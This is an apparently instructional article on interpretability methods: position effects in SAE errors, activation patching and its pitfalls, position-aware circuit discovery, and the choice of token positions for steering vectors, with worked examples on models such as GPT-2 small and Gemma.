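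The error may be low at the start because activations vary less when there is little preceding text, which makes them easier to approximate. Extra training on those positions probably isn't the reason. If every position has equal weight in training, the first ten positions of a 1,024-token text supply only about 1% of the loss.

Because the error rises with position, a text's average error depends on its length. Suppose the error is 0.2 at each of the first ten positions and 1 at every later one. The average error is then 0.6 for a 20-token text and 0.99 for a 1,000-token text. A researcher who compared short harmful prompts with long harmless ones could wrongly conclude that the SAE represents harmful text better. Comparing errors at the same positions would avoid this mistake.

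Several SAE designs from 2026 use more than one token at a time, partly because ordinary SAEs learn many low-level features. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) attributes this to training that rewards reproducing each token's activation separately. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. The paper argues that much of a token's activation has to encode the token's position and what comes next, and that averaging smooths this out.

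Averaging doesn't remove the effect of length, though. With the position effects of −2 and +2 from the earlier example, the average position effect is −2 for a one-token text and 0 for a two-token text. Features from averaged activations therefore still need a length baseline.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each feature keeps a running state that accumulates its earlier activations. Each token adds only about 20 new activations, but the running state usually contains more, most of them small leftovers from earlier tokens. A count of active features in the running state could therefore rise with token position even if the content stayed the same. The paper avoids this by interpreting the new activations at each token instead.

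## Testing positions by intervention

A probe that passes these controls can still read a property that the model doesn't use. In the last layer, for example, a probe may read a lot from positions before the last, but the model doesn't use those activations to predict the next token, because only the last position's activation determines it.

In lower layers, only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information a probe decodes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the probe's direction into SAE features and ranked them by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that ranked high on both measures flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Switching off the same number of features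 that ranked high only on alignment flipped 6%, and switching off random features flipped 1%.

Other models show a similar gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) often recovered a concept's parent category from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions it used only weakly affected the model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects and found that middle-layer activations at the objects' positions affected the answer even though probes read the count poorly there. In the final layers, probes read the count well at the same positions, but the activations no longer affected the answer. Positions where probes score poorly are therefore still worth including in an intervention.

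### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching tests one position in one layer. It needs two prompts that line up token by token but have different answers:

- **Clean:** When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to (answer: "Mary")
- **Corrupted:** When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to (answer: "John")

The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the softmax. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses this measure to patch attention heads. For the residual stream, the steps are:

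1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save its activations and record the logit difference. Suppose it is 3.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference. Suppose it is −1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace h(l,t) at one layer and position with the saved clean activation. Let the later layers compute as usual. Suppose the logit difference is now 2.
4. Calculate the share of the difference that the patch restored:

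```
share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
      = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1))
      = 0.75
```

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position gives a result for each cell of the grid. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, which makes 13 layers if the input counts as layer 0, so this 14-token prompt needs 13 × 14 = 182 patched runs.

A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. The share can fall outside this range, for example if the patched run favours "Mary" even more than the clean run does. The two prompts must also produce clearly different outputs. If their logit differences were 1.0 and 0.9, an error of 0.05 in the patched value would change the share by 0.5.

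You can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, called noising, as a test of whether an activation is necessary. The version above, called denoising, tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give very different results. If two positions both contain the information and the model needs only one, restoring either gives a share of 1, but corrupting either alone has no effect. If the model needs both, corrupting one is enough to change the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring back the clean run's answer.

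### How the important position moves with depth

The two prompts differ only at index 9, the second "John" in the clean prompt and the second "Mary" in the corrupted one (without a BOS token). This determines the results at both ends of the network:

| Layer | First two names (indices 1 and 3) | Second "John" (index 9) | Last token, "to" (index 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | falls | rises |
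| L (after the last block) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At layer 0, patching index 9 turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so it fully restores the clean prediction. The final "to", at index 13, has the same input vector in both prompts, so patching it at this layer has no effect. After the last block, only the activation at index 13 affects the prediction. Between these two points, attention has to carry the information from index 9 to index 13. Wang and colleagues found that heads at the last token first receive the signals about the repeated name, and later heads at the same token copy "Mary".

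Zhang and McCoy also found, in a similar task, that the position where patching changed the answer shifted from the subject of the sentence to its final token as they patched deeper layers of three language models.

Patching the first two names has zero effect because the prompts are identical up to index 8, so the causal mask makes all activations there identical too. The zeros therefore don't show that the model ignores these names. Testing them requires a different corrupted prompt, such as "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", which Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Restoring "Mary" at layer 0 then puts her name back into a text that doesn't mention John, which should raise the logit difference. Patching the activation at "Mary" should still have an effect at later layers, until the late heads have copied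 the name to the last token.

### Why a late patch can have no effect

A null result from patching applies only to the layer and position patched. Once attention has copied information from the second "John" to later positions, replacing the activation at "John" no longer changes the answer. A researcher who patched only late layers might conclude that this token never mattered, although changing that one word in the prompt reverses the answer.

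Gilg and colleagues found both an early and a late null result at one token. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks, then ran the same prompt with the tasks in the opposite order. They copied the activation at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and counted how often the choice flipped:

| Layer patched | Choices flipped |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 | almost none |
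| 25 to 27 | a rising share |
| 28 to 34 | more than half |
| 35 | almost none |

Up to layer 24, the token apparently doesn't yet contain a choice for the patch to transfer. By layer 35, the model has finished reading the choice from it. Probes can still decode the model's preferences from this token well beyond layer 35, so a researcher with only probe scores might pick a layer where the activation no longer affects the choice.

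The researchers also tested whether the token's activation encodes the chosen task itself or only its place in the prompt. On 200 orderings, patching all layers at once flipped about 84% of choices. Changing the labels from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" in the receiving prompt lowered this only to about 75%, but replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to about 31%. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the activation carries both kinds of information. How much it carries of each is uncertain, because the two signals can conflict. If the model prefers the same task in both orders, a patched-in signal for that task pushes the model to keep its original choice, while a signal for the task's place pushes it to switch.

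Patching a single position can also give a null result when the information is spread over several positions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched activations on prompts that tested whether a model could classify a time horizon as short or long. They missed an effect at layer 18 when they patched single positions, but found it when they patched all 34 positions together. Patching whole spans as well as single tokens is a useful check before ruling out a layer.

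### Prompts that don't line up

If one prompt has an extra token, every later index refers to different words in the two runs. If the corrupted prompt says "went back to the store", for example, the second name moves to index 10, and copying the clean activation at index 9 into the corrupted run would replace the comma's activation with the one for "John". The output may change a lot, but only because the patch damaged the model's representation of the sentence.

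The simplest solution is to use names and words with the same number of tokens in both prompts, and to print both token lists. If the lengths have to differ, the researcher can match tokens by role, as Enouen and Galhotra did for the question mark and the template tokens. Rios-Sialer and colleagues matched selected anchor tokens in the two prompts and interpolated the positions between them. With linear interpolation, the middle token of a five-token span would correspond to the middle token of a nine-token span. Tokens paired by interpolation may have different roles, so results at the anchors are easier to interpret.

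Moving an activation to a new index can also move position information, even in a RoPE model. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) includes a control for such effects. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction, and measures how often copying the activations at the instruction tokens from one prompt to the other flips the answer. The control instead copies the activations at the same number of content tokens, whose text is identical in both prompts. Flips in the control would suggest that the patch itself, or the positions of the tokens, can change the answer. The control works best in early layers, because if the content comes after the instruction, its activations in deeper layers may already contain information about the instruction.

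### Choosing the replacement

A researcher can replace an activation with zeros, an average, or an activation from another prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that this choice can change the results, and even which circuit a researcher finds for the same model and task.

If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, the activation at position 0 is the same in every prompt. Replacing it with the activation from another prompt, or with the average across prompts, therefore changes nothing. Replacing it with zeros can disrupt the whole model, which shows that the model depends on this constant vector.

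Activations from another prompt are usually the safest choice for questions about content, because the model actually produces these vectors. The choice of prompt determines what the experiment tests. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" tests how the model tracks which name is repeated, whereas using three unrelated names also tests how it finds and copies "Mary".

Sometimes no single corrupted prompt covers the whole behaviour. Haklay and colleagues also studied Winobias, a dataset that tests whether models use gender stereotypes to decide which profession a pronoun refers to. Changing only the pronoun, or only the order of the professions, would reveal just part of the mechanism, so they replaced activations with averages over 16 examples of four kinds, in which the pronoun was male or female and the correct answer matched or contradicted the stereotype.

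### From activations to connections

Patching h(l,t) affects everything that later layers compute from it. To find out which later component uses the information, researchers test edges, which are the connections between one component's output and another's input. A circuit is a set of components and edges that accounts for a behaviour.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to test connections between components. They replaced the output of one attention head, held all the other heads at their original outputs, and recorded the input that a chosen later component received. They then reran the original prompt with only that input changed, so any effect on the answer had to pass through the chosen component.

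There are far too many edges to test each one this way. If each position has its own copy of every component, a sentence like the one about Mary and John has an average of about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and about 26 million in Llama-3-8B. Edge attribution patching therefore estimates the effects from gradients:

```
effect of edge ≈ (z* − z) · g
```

Here z is the sending component's output on the clean prompt, z* is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiving component's input. For example, if the sending component's output changes by (1, −2) and the gradient is (3, 1), the estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1. The estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient is close to zero, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. A common remedy is to average gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

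### What summing over positions hides

Automatic methods usually add up an edge's scores over all positions and then decide whether the edge belongs in the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* still scores components in this way. Haklay and colleagues identified two problems with it. Take three edges in a ten-token prompt:

| Edge | Scores | Sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
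|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 and −5 at two positions | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | +4 at one position | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | +1 at all ten positions | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The sum ranks edge A last because +5 and −5 cancel out, although A has the strongest effect at any single position. It ranks edge C first, although C has only a weak effect at any position. Adding absolute scores prevents the cancellation but still overrates C.

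Haklay and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They compared the top 1% of edges under different ways of combining the scores. As a control, they used one method on different subsets of the data:

| Comparison | Edges that differed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation: sum or absolute sum over positions | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Overrating: absolute sum or largest absolute score | 17.5% | 3.6% |

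In the top 10%, the differences were still 12.1% and 12.4%, compared with just over 2% in the controls. The method of combining positions therefore affects the ranking much more than the choice of examples does. These figures don't show which ranking is better, so the researchers had to build and test circuits to find out.

### Separate scores for queries, keys and values

Keeping positions apart means that the circuit also needs edges between positions, because attention carries information from one token to another. The ordinary formula covers only edges within one position. Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), adds three edges for each pair of positions in an attention head:

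- **Value:** replace v(j), the vector that the head copies from position j.
- **Key:** replace k(j), which affects how much attention position j receives.
- **Query:** replace q(t), but only where the head matches it with k(j).

For each edge, the method recalculates the head's output at position t with the one replacement. It then multiplies the change in output by the gradient of the output measure at that point.

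Suppose a head at the last token gives "Mary" 80% of its attention and "John" 20%. Copying "Mary" with full attention would raise the logit difference by 5, and copying "John" would lower it by 5. The head therefore contributes 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. If the replacement value for "Mary" has no effect on either name's logit, the contribution falls to −1, so the value edge scores −4. If the replacement key makes the head attend equally to both names, the contribution falls to 0, so the key edge scores −3.

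The key and value edges can also have very different scores. If the corrupted prompt has another name in the same role, its key may attract as much attention as the key of "Mary". The key edge then scores near zero while the value edge scores high. The researcher learns that the name matters because of what the head copies, but still has to find what directs the head to that position.

To build the circuit, the method starts from the output at the last token. At each step it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the existing circuit. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, the method removes any component that has no path from the input.

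### Labelled spans for texts of different length

Scores for separate positions are easy to average if every prompt has the same template and length. For prompts that differ, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that every prompt shares. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both have the label "subject", even though they differ in length.

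Each span counts as one position in the circuit. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of all matching token-level edges, averaged over the prompts. To test the circuit on a prompt, the method converts each span back into its tokens.

Positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span, so important tokens need spans of their own. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas from 15 example prompts, with or without a mask showing which tokens affect the output most. One task used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits of the first year into one span. With the mask, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did.

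The automatic schemas were mostly usable. For the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, Claude's labels met the formal rules in at least 92% of prompts, and a human annotator agreed with 87% to 92% of the labelled spans. Haklay and colleagues dropped prompts whose labels broke the rules. They kept prompts whose labels followed the rules but were wrong, because finding such errors automatically isn't feasible in most datasets.

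### Are position-aware circuits better?

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when the researcher switches off everything else. Haklay and colleagues mainly report how often the circuit predicts the same next token as the full model. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it.

Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits in all three tasks: the name sentences in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the year sentences in GPT-2 small, and Winobias in Llama-3-8B. On the year sentences, they were about as faithful as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude more edges. Part of this difference is probably automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position, but the result still means that most of those copies of each edge weren't needed.

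Circuits found using schemas made with the mask were about as faithful as those found using human schemas. For the name sentences in Llama-3-8B, the mask-based schemas did slightly better in the main results, but repeated runs showed no clear difference. The human schema for this task came from work on GPT-2 small, so it may not suit a larger model.

Faithfulness doesn't always rise steadily with circuit size. The Winobias prompts included only cases where Llama gave the wrong, stereotyped answer. Small circuits often gave the correct answer instead, and larger ones became more biased. The researchers suggest that some components support both answers. Testing only one circuit size could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about what the full model does.

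The method is also limited to prompts whose spans come in the same order. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" contain the same roles, but the name to predict comes first in one and second in the other. The causal mask lets information flow only from left to right, so an edge from the first name to the second would connect different roles in the two sentences. Haklay and colleagues therefore had to treat the two name orders as separate datasets. A single span covering both names would allow one dataset, but it would mix the signals the method is meant to separate.

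*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies PEAP to models that rate texts, a task that requires comparing passages at separate positions. The study uses prompt pairs in both directions, so an edge can raise the rating in one pair and lower it in the other. It corrects for this so that the edge's scores don't cancel when combined across examples.

### A check in which positions made little difference

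A June 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues seems to point the other way. They asked whether models use different circuits to copy rare and common tokens. In the copying task, the model has to predict "D" after a text such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits contained different edges, but circuits from one band generally worked on the others too.

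Their main method made one decision per edge for all positions, so it could have missed differences in where the bands use an edge. To check this, they calculated a gradient-based score for every edge at every position and compared the bands by cosine similarity:

| Scores | Similarity between bands, range over models |
|---|---|
| Summed over positions | 0.948 to 0.987 |
| Kept separate by position | 0.949 to 0.982 |

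Cancellation between positions removed only 7% to 13% of the total absolute score. The pattern of scores across positions differed slightly but consistently between bands. For edges that two circuits shared, the similarity of these patterns was 0.981 to 0.995 within a band and 0.978 to 0.990 between bands.

This check doesn't contradict Haklay and colleagues, because two circuits can be very similar even if summing scores across positions hides the same edge in both. For example, if an edge scores +5 at one position and −5 at another in every frequency band, its sum is 0 in every band. The bands look the same with or without summing, but only the separate scores reveal the edge.

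The copying task is also a limited test of how much position matters. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical for the first 17 tokens, so every score there is exactly zero. Of the five remaining positions, the last accounts for 64% to 74% of the total score. Scores could cancel more across positions in a task with relevant names at several places in the sentence.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also note that they scored edges by position but didn't search for new circuits by position, and that they didn't test whether position-specific circuits from one band work on another. The check therefore can't show whether position-aware circuits would be smaller or more faithful for this task. It also can't separate differences in which edges the bands use from differences in where they use them.

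Their main result was that repeated searches on the same frequency band found different edges that worked equally well. So if a search for a position-aware circuit finds an edge at one position in one dataset and at another position in a second, that alone isn't evidence of two mechanisms. Testing each circuit on the other dataset would give stronger evidence, provided the test keeps only the selected edges. In the copying study, keeping all outgoing edges of the selected components raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

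### Where to add a steering vector

Steering adds a vector to activations while the model runs, usually to make some behaviour more or less likely. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) writes the choice of positions as a switch m(t), which is 1 where the vector is added and 0 elsewhere:

```
steered h(l,t) = h(l,t) + m(t) α v
```

The vector v has length 1, and α sets the steering strength. Because of the causal mask, a vector added at position t can affect only that position and later ones. Steering only the last prompt token therefore doesn't change how the model processes the earlier tokens, while steering the whole prompt does.

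The number of positions also changes the suitable strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four common choices and uses these maximum strengths:

| Positions steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are settings from the experiments rather than measured limits, but they differ by a factor of up to 27. A comparison at one fixed strength could make steering at the last token look useless or steering at all tokens look destructive.

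The usual method steers every position equally. *A Coin Flip Per Token* instead steers a random share of positions, or only a window at the start of the prompt, to balance the effect on behaviour against the fluency of the text. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how an instruction in the prompt changes the activations at later tokens, and found that the size of the change varies a lot between positions. In some layers, almost no new change appeared except at the first few tokens of the question. Adding the same vector at every position therefore imitates the effect of a prompt poorly.

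The same vector also has less effect where activations have a very large norm. In the middle of Llama-3.2-3B, the norm is 42 at ordinary positions and 593 at position 0. Adding a vector of length 20 at a right angle to the activation therefore turns it by about 25 degrees at an ordinary position, but by only about 2 degrees at position 0. After normalisation, the input to later layers at position 0 would be almost unchanged.

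Steering can have different effects even at neighbouring positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write multiple-choice questions and used steering to move the correct answer from option A to option B. Steering at the second-last token had a stronger and more stable effect than steering at the last one. Random vectors at high strength had about 40% of the intended vector's effect, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that a vector has the intended meaning. Steering could also change the question and its options.

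### Why the best position to read may not be the best to change

A probe works best where the model has gathered the relevant information in a consistent form. But an intervention has to come early enough for later layers to use it, at a position they still read from.

Gilg and colleagues probed and steered Gemma-3-27B at different token positions. Their main probe reads the end-of-turn token at layer 32. To change the model's choice between two tasks, they took a probe direction from that same token, added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. (One appendix calls the end-of-turn token the steering position, but the main experiment steers the task tokens.) At layer 23, going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive setting raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 1% to 99%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

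This kind of steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26, whereas patching the end-of-turn token flipped most choices only in layers 28 to 34. The model probably evaluates the tasks at their own tokens first, then collects the choice at the end-of-turn token. By layer 32, the choice is easy to read at the end-of-turn token, but it is too late for changes to the task tokens to have much effect.

An accurate probe may also give a vector that barely steers the model. Predicted preferences correlated with actual preferences at 0.946 in Qwen-3.5-122B, compared with 0.874 at the layer where the researchers steered Gemma. Yet steering changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks and six layers, so another layer or method might work.

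A vector can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally depend on it. Gilg and colleagues could change Gemma's choices by adding a preference direction, but when they removed that direction from every token, the model made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs, perhaps because other directions carry the same information.

The best layer and direction for reading a property can also differ from the best ones for changing it. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study, the best probe was at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Sadeghi and Becker kept the position the same, reading at the last token of a text and steering from the last prompt token onwards. In 59 of their 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the two classes' averages than the best direction for probing was.

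Sadeghi and Becker also compare directions at strengths that produce equal side effects, which they measure as the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. The same approach would make comparisons between positions fairer. The researcher would adjust the strength at each position until the side effects match, then measure the change in behaviour and compare it with the change random vectors cause at the same position.
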